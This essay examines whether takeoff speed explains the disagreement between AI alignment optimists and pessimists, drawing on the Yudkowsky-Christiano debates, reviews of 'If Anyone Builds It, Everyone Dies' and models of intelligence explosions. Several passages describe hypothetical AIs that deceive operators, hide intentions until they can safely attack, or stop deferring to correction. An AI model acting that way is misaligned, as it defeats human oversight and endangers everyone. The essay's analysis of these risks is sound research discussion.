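# Is takeoff speed the main crux between alignment optimists and pessimists?

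## What takeoff speed means, and how the debates of 2008 and 2021 made it a dividing line

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, even when it could pursue others. The researchers who worry most about it are thinking of superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, because a misaligned superintelligence might permanently take control from humanity. They disagree widely about how likely that is. "Optimists" think alignment will probably succeed and "pessimists" think it will probably fail, but the labels are relative, and many optimists still see a serious risk of catastrophe.

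One common explanation for the disagreement between alignment optimists and pessimists is takeoff speed, which is how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If this explanation is right, takeoff speed is the crux, meaning the claim that would change your conclusion if you changed your mind about it. A pessimist who came to expect a takeoff of ten years instead of ten days should then become much more hopeful.

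Takeoff speed is easy to confuse with timelines and with continuity. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter, uses "timelines" for how long it will be until advanced AI arrives and "takeoff" for what happens afterwards, so someone can consistently expect human-level AI in forty years and superintelligence a week later. Continuity means that each AI system is only slightly more capable than the one before, and a continuous takeoff can still be fast. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares this to Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away. In the forecast he was discussing, by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

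People often call that kind of forecast "slow takeoff", which is confusing because Davidson's "slow" would be "moderate" on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scale. As AI Impacts gives it, that scale has slow takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. Some writers have abandoned the word, and *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

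### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

The argument took shape in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on a blog. Alexander, who read the debate at the time, summarises both positions in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improved many technologies over decades or centuries, each improvement helped with the next, and no single day marked the change. Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion, which he and others also call FOOM, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and so makes further improvement faster. He thought that once researchers had something like a human-level AI, extra computing power and the AI's own work on AI design would make it superintelligent in between a few hours and a few years, depending on when you start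 counting.

A sudden takeoff would also be local, meaning that whoever has the first system controls the process, while the outcome of a gradual one would depend on ordinary competition among companies and governments. Alexander also explains why takeoff speed became important for alignment. A gradual takeoff leaves time to test AIs slightly below human level and to bring governments on board, whereas a sudden one requires researchers to have the theory ready beforehand, with no trial and error.

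Underlying the dispute was a disagreement about generality. In a 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky recalled that Hanson had thought developers would have to train AI separately on many specific domains. Yudkowsky had answered that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars anyway. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, then turned out to be simpler in design and broader in ability than even Yudkowsky had argued for. He counted that as a loss for Hanson and a mistake of his own. Hanson had also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has moved much faster than brain uploading. So someone needed to restate the gradualist case with machine learning as the starting point.

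### Christiano's test

In a 2018 essay called "Takeoff Speeds", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test: takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year (2^(1/4) − 1), and one that doubles in one year grows 100%. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, which is a little under 3% a year. So in Christiano's "slow" world, the economy grows about six times faster than today for four years before the first one-year doubling.

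His argument for expecting this has two steps. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing almost as much growth and military power as the better one would. The argument depends mostly on the second step, which is the one Yudkowsky attacked.

Christiano is usually called the "optimist" in the debate, though the label fits him poorly. According to Alexander, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In the 2021 debate, he framed his own predictions in terms of what would happen "before doom" or "before the end times".

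That debate took place in a chatroom over two days in September 2021. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published it almost unedited in a series called the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed what a "slow" takeoff would look like inside AI research. Christiano said that at some point AI will make the whole field move twice as fast, after accounting for practical bottlenecks. He said it might then take just another 6 months to double the speed again, then 3 months, and so on.

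These numbers fit a simple assumption, that every doubling of speed costs the same amount of research: as much as the field would do in one year at its original pace. At double speed the field gets through that in 6 months, at four times the speed in 3 months, at eight times in six weeks. Counting from the first doubling, the total is

6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 / (1 − ½) = 12 months.

Nine months in, research is running at eight times its old speed, and a little after eleven months, at thirty-two times. The pattern would have to break before month twelve, since nothing physical speeds up without limit. Yet even this illustration, which is the gradualist's, puts most of the acceleration into a single year. Yudkowsky thought the gap between AI that is mediocre at improving itself and AI that is great at it might be a month, or possibly an hour. The two men disagreed about whether takeoff would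 last a year or so or only weeks or less, and neither was defending a takeoff lasting decades, as Hanson did.

### Yudkowsky's replies

In his best-known reply, he said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. He argued that natural selection had no time to add many genes after humans and chimps split from their common ancestor, so a small change to a chimp-like design must have been enough to make nuclear engineering and spaceflight possible, though no ancestor had practised either. If the space of possible minds contains one such step, AI developers may come across it too.

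Christiano had anticipated this in his essay. He argued that evolution was never selecting chimps for science or technology, and that things nobody is optimising for can change very quickly. AI companies, he argued, will be optimising for usefulness throughout, so they will take any easy gains long before those gains can add up to a sudden jump. Alexander uses the analogy of a firm that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to have a sales department. When it finally starts one, sales explode, but only because the oversight was so strange.

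Yudkowsky replied that you can't work out the curve of AI progress just by pointing to a difference between evolution and AI companies. In his view, Christiano had explained away the one known case of general intelligence appearing, then gone back to treating smooth progress as the default. I think this objection is fair, but a single case with an unusual selection process is also weak evidence for a sudden jump. Alexander was persuaded that the chimp analogy shouldn't count for much.

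The second reply was about feedback loops. Christiano had written that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it became great at it. Yudkowsky answered with the example of a nuclear pile, whose behaviour depends on the neutron multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. He said there is a huge gap in behaviour between a factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. The arithmetic supports this. Over 10,000 generations, a reaction at 0.999 shrinks to about one part in 22,000 of its starting size, while one at 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold. The builders of the first pile in Chicago did have an almost critical pile an hour before they had a critical one, but that precursor gave nobody time to prepare.

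The analogy shows that a continuous input can produce an abrupt output, but not that AI research has such a threshold. Christiano's own 6-and-3-month series is also a runaway feedback loop, but it starts from a pace people can observe.

Yudkowsky's remaining examples concern smooth technological progress with abrupt effects. In one, an AI can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It looks harmless because it won't act against them while it would get caught. After a slight improvement, it is sure it can hide everything, and it attacks. In another, regulation limits what AI changes. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes very little difference if approval takes years, and the same goes for houses and self-driving cars. He therefore expected world output to stay on trend, growing about 5% a year, until everyone died.

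The regulation point differs from the others because it would make Christiano's test fail even if AI capabilities rose perfectly smoothly, since the test measures the economy. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* treats the speed of capabilities and the speed of impact as separate quantities for this reason. Some of the disagreement in the 2021 log is about how much regulation would slow AI's economic impact, rather than about AI itself.

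### Christiano's answer, and the search for a bet

Christiano answered that whatever the world-ending system does, "there were earlier systems that could do practically the same thing". If the final system could go from ordinary to overwhelming in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could do it in a month, and that system would have acted first. He didn't believe in a "weird powerful prototype" that leaps from doing nothing to doing something enormous. Jumps like AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, happen when a large laboratory enters a field that individual programmers had occupied. He expected that by the time AI is close to transforming the world, an industry with trillions of dollars behind it would already have made the easy gains.

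Yudkowsky replied that this describes a world without secrets. The Wright Flyer accounted for a tiny share of transport spending, and nobody else had a comparable team building a system like AlphaGo. Even with a trillion dollars invested in AI, he argued, the decisive system could come from a project outside the mainstream.

You would think that views this far apart would imply different things about the next few years. The two men spent much of the conversation looking for such a difference and mostly failed. They tried Codex, OpenAI's new coding model: Christiano predicted modest value at first and then steady growth, but Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap in two would entitle him to much surprise. They tried a year of 10% world growth, which Yudkowsky agreed would look like Christiano's story coming true, though his own model didn't forbid it. Christiano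 complained that the bet could only resolve in Yudkowsky's favour at the end of the world. (They later managed one bet, on AI and mathematics.)

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the exchange in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2022), thought the two sides were mostly talking past each other. He listed the ideas behind each side's view and believed all of them to some degree.

More important for the question of cruxes, Yudkowsky twice granted the slow case. First he imagined a crude language model persuading voters to accept open borders and new housing, so that world output doubles over four years before anyone develops "real AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI with the breadth of human thought). "FINE. SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES," he wrote. Later he gave the same answer to a scenario in which a company earns money from a superhuman translator for six months before the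 world ends. Earlier in the same commentary he had explained why he thought warning signs would not help. If operators saw an early AI avoiding things they would object to, he expected them simply to be pleased with it. Even if they did back off and try to align it, which he thought unrealistically dignified, he expected them to fail and someone else to go ahead.

This is only partial evidence that takeoff speed was not a crux for the most prominent pessimist, because in both stories the slow part comes before the dangerous system arrives. He granted gradual economic change, but not smooth progress all the way up. The next day he considered something closer to that, with AGI emerging from many small innovations by many competitors. He said he still expected everyone to die, but he also still expected "weird, discontinuous, and fatal behaviors". It is hard to tell from the log whether he would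 stay as pessimistic if he gave up the discontinuity entirely. He and Christiano came back to the matter in 2022, when they exchanged lists of their reasons.

### Ngo: can AI be brilliant without being dangerous?

Several other conversations in the series continued the takeoff argument, but the ones with Richard Ngo and with Shah were mainly about alignment itself. Ngo, an AI researcher, opened his by saying he was more optimistic because at some point AIs will do most of the alignment work. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to do that would already be too dangerous to use, and Ngo immediately said that this seemed like a crux for him.

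The disagreement is about how far intelligence can be separated from agency, which is roughly the pursuit of goals in the world. Ngo found it plausible that people could build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic. Humans evolved by acting in the world to survive, while developers can train an AI to answer questions or prove theorems. He said GPT-3 could already do some reasoning tasks without being very agentic.

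Yudkowsky replied that nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones, because the two problems have too much in common. He thought the same was true of hard science and steering the world, because both involve searching through possible actions for those that lead to a chosen result. His colleague Nate Soares used the analogy of a laser, in a passage that MIRI quotes in its index to the series. He argued that a plan that can hit a distant target in all sorts of conditions has to correct for obstacles such as fog and mirrors, and that humans trying to shut the AI down are another such obstacle.

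Yudkowsky conceded that an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on domains like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He worried more about one at the level of Einstein. In a marginal note on a statement of Ngo's views, he added that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. But he denied that proving theorems resembles the work that would make the world safe.

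Takeoff speed is a secondary point in Ngo's statement. He thought Yudkowsky expected little useful action from governments partly because Yudkowsky expected a faster takeoff and partly because he had a lower opinion of governments. Ngo gave more weight to continuity. He saw a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence, along which many AIs could be useful but not yet dangerous. Yudkowsky doubted that systems like GPT could keep moving along that spectrum to human depth.

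### Shah: why would good behaviour fail to carry over?

In his November discussion with Yudkowsky, logged as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, Shah agreed that a superintelligence pursuing the wrong goal would be catastrophic, but asked why its goal would so surely be wrong.

They discussed an example in which developers train an AI on tasks where it is too weak to do harm, such as replying to emails, and humans judge whether the replies are good. The developers then hope the good behaviour carries over to tasks where the AI could do enormous harm. Yudkowsky objected, "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail." Corrigibility is, roughly, the disposition to let people correct you or shut you down. He expected the AI to stay competent on the new tasks but stop deferring to people, an idea that Soares later developed as the "sharp left turn".

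Soares reasoned that training constantly pushes an AI towards ways of thinking that succeed across many domains, because they are latent in every problem it faces, while the particular values developers want are not in the problems at all. Shah doubted the claim about values. He said that a great many human values are latent in the text of the internet, and that training on human feedback is not very far removed from values. He saw no particular reason for the scheme to work and no huge reason for it to fail, and the other side's near-certainty that it would fail puzzled him.

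Shah named two cruxes, the difficulty of alignment and the prospects for global coordination, and thought the first was bigger. Soares was reluctant to agree because he wasn't convinced Shah had understood which problems worried Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had asked readers not to describe any of his replies as his main argument, since he tailored them to whoever he was talking to. So these logs are good evidence of what Ngo and Shah doubted, but weaker evidence of why Yudkowsky is pessimistic.

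Near the end, Shah tried a different diagnosis that brought takeoff speed back into the discussion. Yudkowsky kept saying that people must get alignment right on the first try. Shah said this is clearly true in one sense, because if alignment fails the first time you build a superintelligence you can't control, you die. In another sense, it means that nothing you try on weaker, controllable systems tells you much about the one that matters. Shah mostly rejected this second claim, and suspected that accepting it would explain a lot of the confidence in doom. He could think of three arguments for it. Weaker systems might respond well to alignment methods only because they lack the core of general intelligence. They might already be misaligned and behaving well to survive. Or takeoff might be so fast that nobody has time to study the last safe systems before the first dangerous one.

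Yudkowsky answered that early failures do teach something. After failing to produce strong AI over a summer, the researchers of the 1950s Dartmouth project learned that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but not how to solve it in 1957.

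## Arguments over whether a slower takeoff would make alignment solvable

In 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a list of reasons to expect that the first superintelligence will kill everyone. Christiano replied in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" with 19 points of agreement and a longer list of disagreements. He agreed with much of Yudkowsky's case, including that AI had a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, and that this could look like an abrupt coup. He also expected AI to go from having a large impact to making the world unrecognisable within years, with a real chance that it would take only months.

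Christiano said such a short transition makes alignment harder, but he still thought Yudkowsky was far too confident of failure. Many of his disagreements with Yudkowsky are about what people can learn and do before the dangerous systems arrive.

### The first critical try

In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky traces most of the danger to the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI able to disempower humanity, because a failure then could not be undone. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would learn within a hundred years which alignment ideas work.

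Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often blurs the two claims that Shah had separated in 2021. He accepted that the first critical try has to succeed, but rejected the idea that nobody can learn anything about alignment before then. He said researchers already had small models of alignment failures to study, and that their methods did not yet meet existing standards for understanding the inside of an AI. He expected a lot of feedback about what works.

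Yudkowsky says in "AGI Ruin" that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but he expects it to miss problems that matter. As in his discussion with Shah, he doubts that good behaviour learned in safe conditions will carry over to dangerous ones, where he also expects new problems to appear.

He supports this with a rough estimate. One problem he expects is that an AI will deceive its operators by looking more aligned than it is. If we know nothing about the order in which alignment problems appear, we might guess that this one comes around the middle, in which case about half of the problems will first appear after AIs have started to deceive people. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all of them, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work when the real problems appear.

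Christiano answered that researchers can study deception in advance too. If they fail to solve it, everyone dies regardless of the other problems, and if they solve it, they can see those problems and work on them. This is a good reply to the estimate because the hidden half of the problems then adds much less to the risk than it first seems, though it assumes that a solution to deception in weaker systems will keep working in stronger ones.

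Yudkowsky doubts that a slower takeoff would make alignment solvable because he sees the move from low to high intelligence as a drastic change in conditions. Christiano said that no foreseeable way of building AI requires such a leap, since developers can keep training their systems as the systems gradually become more intelligent.

That is a claim about continuity more than speed. Christiano found Yudkowsky's claims about hard thresholds much more implausible than his claims about takeoff speeds. Yudkowsky also separated the one-try problem from the time available, writing that having only one critical try would still be a terrible threat to humanity by historical standards, even with unlimited time to prepare. So even the slowest takeoff would leave him very worried, though he didn't say how much less worried he would be than with a fast one.

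### Whether AI would help in time

Speed matters more in Christiano's argument about AI research assistants. He expected AIs to help generate ideas, find problems with them and propose changes well before AIs could double the pace of AI research. He thought that by the time they could, they could also greatly accelerate alignment research.

If he is right, the length of a takeoff in calendar time is a poor measure of how much alignment research fits into it. If AI made alignment research ten times as fast, a one-year takeoff would hold ten years' worth of research at the old pace. The danger would depend on whether alignment research speeds up as much as capabilities research.

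The doubling Christiano described may already have happened at one company. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, the independent evaluator where she works. Her colleagues found that Anthropic's AI capabilities advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI automation is probably most of the reason the faster pace has continued. They measured capabilities, so their result doesn't show whether alignment research has kept up.

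Christiano acknowledged the obvious objection that if humans can't solve alignment, AIs may not be able to either. Yudkowsky adds that humans couldn't check the AIs' proposals. Christiano thought they probably could, because in almost every field of research it is much easier to check an answer than to come up with one. But that pattern may not hold when an AI is trying to deceive the people checking its work, which most researchers don't do.

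In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more and more on AIs for their safety work. Checking everything the AIs produce slows the work down, she said, but not checking gives the AIs the power to take over. A faster takeoff would presumably make people more tempted to stop checking.

People usually solve technical problems by building things and fixing what fails. Christiano's largest concession was that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial pressure won't force them to solve it until it is too late. He thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder but affected the scientific one less. He also agreed that no existing plan was particularly likely to work without a lot of iteration, in which people find and fix failures in systems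 too weak to cause a catastrophe. A slower takeoff gives people more time to do this, but they still have to decide to use that time.

### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the general public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with present or foreseeable methods would kill everyone, and call for a worldwide halt.

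In *More Was Possible*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that their conclusion depends on a fast takeoff they barely defend. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence, and that people rarely solve hard technical problems without learning from mistakes. Collier thought this assumes that today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence for us to learn anything about it from them. If progress is continuous, she wrote, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one try. She pointed out that AI progress has followed fairly predictable trends, and that AIs have spent plenty of time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, a gap Yudkowsky once predicted they would cross almost at once.

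An early version of Collier's review had said that everything in the book rested on an intelligence explosion. Alignment researcher Max Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Yudkowsky and Soares had deliberately written their takeover story about an AI that can't improve itself much until it has disempowered humanity. Takeoff speed is also absent from the book's claims that AI minds are alien, that training won't reliably make them kind, and that they will want power. Harms added that continuous progress can itself lead to an intelligence explosion.

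Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have just noticed heading for Earth. People already have spacecraft and know a lot that would help to deflect it, but they get only one attempt because a miss kills everyone. Similarly, researchers may learn something from an AI that tries to take over and fails, but they don't gain experience with AIs strong enough to succeed. Harms agreed that going slowly would help. In his view, Yudkowsky thinks the work people do beforehand is insufficient rather than irrelevant.

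Collier replied in a comment that her language about the intelligence explosion had been too extreme and inaccurate. She maintained the narrower claim that the book's scenario only makes sense if there is a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and the systems before it. In the current text of her review, she also writes that it is hard to believe that doom is certain without such a discontinuity.

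Harms seems right that continuity doesn't give anyone a second attempt at a lethal problem. But a single attempt can have good odds after a lot of relevant practice. The first attempt at a crewed Moon landing succeeded, two months after another crew had flown a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. The engineers could rely on that rehearsal because they knew that gravity and rocket engines would work the same way in the last 15 kilometres. The two sides disagree about whether alignment methods will keep working in the same way, and a slower takeoff doesn't settle that.

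MIRI's staff expect the transition to be fast. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., August 2025) says that AI with human-level generality is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence. But Rob Bensinger has also said that slower progress would help only as much as having ten years instead of one would have helped alchemists turn lead into gold. The comparison works only if alignment researchers understand their problem as poorly as the alchemists understood theirs, so it depends on how hard alignment is.

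The philosopher Will MacAskill, who also reviewed the book critically, asked how anyone could be so sure that future alignment work would be "insufficient". That work could include help from AIs near human level, and extra time gained by keeping misaligned AIs under control or making deals with them. Anyone who says that only a global moratorium would make a meaningful difference has to be confident that all of this together will fail.

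MacAskill thinks that asking whether humans can align a superintelligence skips the important period. He would ask first whether humans can align or control an AI slightly below human level, then whether humans and that AI together can align the next one, and so on. This is close to Christiano's picture, and it works only if each step is small enough for the previous system to help.

MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1–10%. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years' worth of progress at current rates. Some others expect more than ten years' worth, a possibility he takes seriously. He said that this difference in expected takeoff speed might well explain much of why he is more optimistic than some researchers who share his general outlook, including his view that many partial measures are worth trying. He didn't say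 that it explains his disagreement with Yudkowsky.

### Cotra's case that speed divides people

Cotra (2026) thinks takeoff speed explains much more, writing in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that it "has always been at the heart of the disagreement". She observed that many people who aren't worried about AI now expect AGI within a few years, so timelines no longer separate them from people who are worried. She suspects that the unworried group expects AGI to take a very long time to transform the world.

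Cotra measures takeoff speed by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress at the old human pace would happen in each calendar year afterward if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields.

On the fast view, AI spends months improving its own software until it is vastly superhuman, then takes months, weeks or even days to produce technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical work of making chips and machines before the feedback loop can speed up much, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think AI might only speed up research modestly or keep it from slowing down.

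She described a panel that shows how people can use the word "AGI" for very different futures. The moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do, and seven or eight of the roughly ten panellists thought it would probably arrive by 2030. Eight also thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked about the apparent contradiction, some said we more or less have AGI already.

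In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra said that people's worry about AI correlates very strongly with how much they expect it to speed up science and industry. People who want to accelerate AI often expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like to shorten that to 35. People who fear a catastrophe expect an upheaval lasting perhaps a year or a week, and would like to stretch it to ten years.

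This is Cotra's impression from many conversations, and it is plausible for the people she has in mind. If AI will only keep the economy growing at 2% a year, it is hard to see how it could take over the world. But her impression is weaker evidence about what divides alignment optimists from pessimists. She says that people who worry about extinction from AI all expect extreme technological progress in the coming decades. Christiano and Yudkowsky would both count as believers in takeoff on her scale, and they still disagree about alignment.

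Her examples mostly concern how powerful AI will be. She argues that misaligned AIs could drive humanity extinct if they could easily design a plague and then build machines to survive without us. Faster technological progress makes that more likely, but we can't infer from it whether the AIs will be misaligned.

### OpenAI's argument for starting early

Some people have considered takeoff speed in their planning. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought short timelines and a slow takeoff were the safest combination. A long wait followed by a slow takeoff would give people even more time, but the argument is that a long wait makes a slow takeoff less likely.

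The main reason to expect that building AI sooner would slow takeoff is "compute overhang", which is existing computing power that developers haven't yet used to build the most capable AI they could. Suppose developers pause for ten years while chip factories keep working. When the pause ends, they can train on a huge stock of better chips, and capabilities may jump. If they instead use new chips as they become available, progress should come in smaller steps. Altman also thought that shorter timelines would make coordination easier, because only a few companies were then building the most advanced AI and more might join them later.

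The plan trades time before takeoff for time during it. Suppose starting early takes away six months before takeoff and makes the takeoff three months longer. The trade makes sense only if a month of safety research during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. It could be, because researchers would be working on systems much more like the dangerous ones and would have better AI assistants.

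One objection is that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company can't simply choose a slow takeoff. The overhang argument also requires chips to keep improving regardless of what AI developers do. But demand from AI companies gives chipmakers a reason to build more factories, so racing ahead could increase the supply of chips as well as use it up. Chip production might also be easier for governments to slow than software development, because it relies on a fragile supply chain across several countries.

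A few months later, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that the leading developers could slow takeoff more directly by agreeing to limit how much AI capabilities grow each year. That would not require short timelines, but it would require the kind of coordination that Christiano thought had often failed even when the stakes were clear.

MacAskill tentatively holds a view like Altman's original one. He leans towards thinking that faster progress now is mildly good, because an intelligence explosion that starts while chips are scarcer should be slower, and because society would recognize the problem earlier, though he says he keeps changing his mind. In either version, the extra months during takeoff help only if people can use them to make alignment work.

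### How speed can be a crux for only one side

MacAskill can be right that takeoff speed explains much of his optimism even if Harms is right that pessimism doesn't depend on it. In an illustration with invented numbers, two people, A and B, each estimate the chance of a fast takeoff and the chance of doom (a permanent loss of human control) with and without one.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fast takeoff | 80% | 20% |
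| Chance of doom if takeoff is fast | 95% | 50% |
| Chance of doom if takeoff is slow | 90% | 10% |
| Total chance of doom | 94% | 18% |
| Total after adopting the other's view of speed | 91% | 42% |

Each total is the average of the two chances of doom, weighted by how likely each takeoff is. For A it is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 90% = 94%, and for B it is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. If B came to agree with A about speed, B's total would more than double, to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If A came to agree with B about speed, A's total would fall only slightly, to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 90% = 91%.

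Speed is therefore close to a crux for B, who might well support very different policies at 42% than at 18%, but it isn't one for A. This is because B thinks a fast takeoff would be 40 percentage points worse than a slow one, while A thinks it would be only 5 points worse.

Evidence about speed alone could not make A and B agree. A would still put the chance that alignment fails at 90% if a slow takeoff were certain, while B would put it at only 50% if a fast one were. If A kept the same view of speed but adopted B's estimates of how likely alignment is to fail in each case, A's overall estimate would fall from 94% to 42%.

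A and B also disagree about takeoff speed, so in a survey of people like them, those who expect a fast takeoff would be more pessimistic. To find out how much of the pessimism comes from speed, you would have to ask each person how likely doom is in a fast takeoff and in a slow one.

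## Evidence on takeoff speed, and on whether it explains views of risk

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on only one bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that this counted.

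Yudkowsky had given this result a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, and the ratio of these probabilities doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to have the better picture of AI should now give Yudkowsky 67%, and someone who had given him 25% should now give him 40%. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of only 1.1, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. Christiano added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so it would also be reasonable to barely update.

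The bet was mostly about how soon AI would get good at mathematics. Christiano did say in advance that a gold medal might raise his chance of a "hard" takeoff from 30% to 50%, since it would suggest that progress depends more on bursts of engineering effort than on smooth scaling. But few people had invested in theorem proving, so the result couldn't test his claim that progress is continuous in crowded fields. He also said he would update less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is roughly what happened. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) judged the five problems AI solved to be no harder than ones it could already solve, and the sixth to be much harder than anything it had solved.

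### Historical jumps and a model of the feedback loop

Technologies have sometimes jumped far ahead of their earlier trends. In 2020 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts published a study of about three dozen technological trends and found ten events that each delivered more than a century of progress at the earlier rate in one step. The first nuclear weapons, for example, delivered thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate in explosive power per kilogram. Such jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole, because the researchers started from cases that people had suggested as likely jumps. Past technologies also didn't do research on their own successors, as AI might, and that feedback loop is the main reason to expect a fast takeoff.

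In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden model the loop once AI has fully automated AI research, assuming the supply of chips stays fixed and only software improves. Their key parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research ever done on it doubles.

In the simplest version, software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research per month. But the next doubling also needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, because the easy ideas have gone. Each doubling therefore takes

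2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, each takes about 35% longer and the explosion fizzles out. If r is exactly 1, they all take the same time. If r is 1.2, which is about the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range, each takes 11% less time, and the eleventh takes about a third as long as the first. Christiano's illustration from 2021 is much more explosive, because a fixed research cost for every doubling makes r infinite.

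This model has a threshold at r = 1, much like the one in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile, but crossing it has a far less dramatic effect. A pile goes through thousands of generations very quickly, while Davidson and Houlden's assumptions about the limits of software allow only about 20 to 50 doublings. With r at 1.001, the fiftieth doubling would take about 3% less time than the first.

Davidson and Houlden considered values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, along with a range of starting speeds and limits. They estimated a roughly 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same period. Either would be fast by normal standards, but much slower than the takeoff over hours or weeks that Yudkowsky considered possible. The estimate is also no more reliable than the range for r,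 which includes values where progress slows down.

### Steady models and a flood of proofs

By late 2026 AI was doing part of this research, and people inside one company described its effect quite differently. In October Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), from the news site Decrypt, added that Google's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

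The same month, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company's AI development was accelerating and that models had begun helping to build their successors, according to *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called this kind of self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he did not claim the process runs on its own.

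These statements conflict less than they seem to. If each gain is harder to find than the last, a lab needs more and more research to keep progressing at the same pace, and AI can do much of that research without speeding up progress. Automating one part of the work also has a limited effect on the whole. If coding took 30% of researchers' time and AI made it ten times faster, research overall would go only 1 / (0.7 + 0.03) ≈ 1.4 times as fast. But Kavukcuoglu was speaking weeks after the October report, and things may have changed in between. Labs may also differ, since METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

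Progress in mathematics looks much more abrupt. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. In mid-2025 the big news was the Olympiad gold medals. Sixteen months later, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

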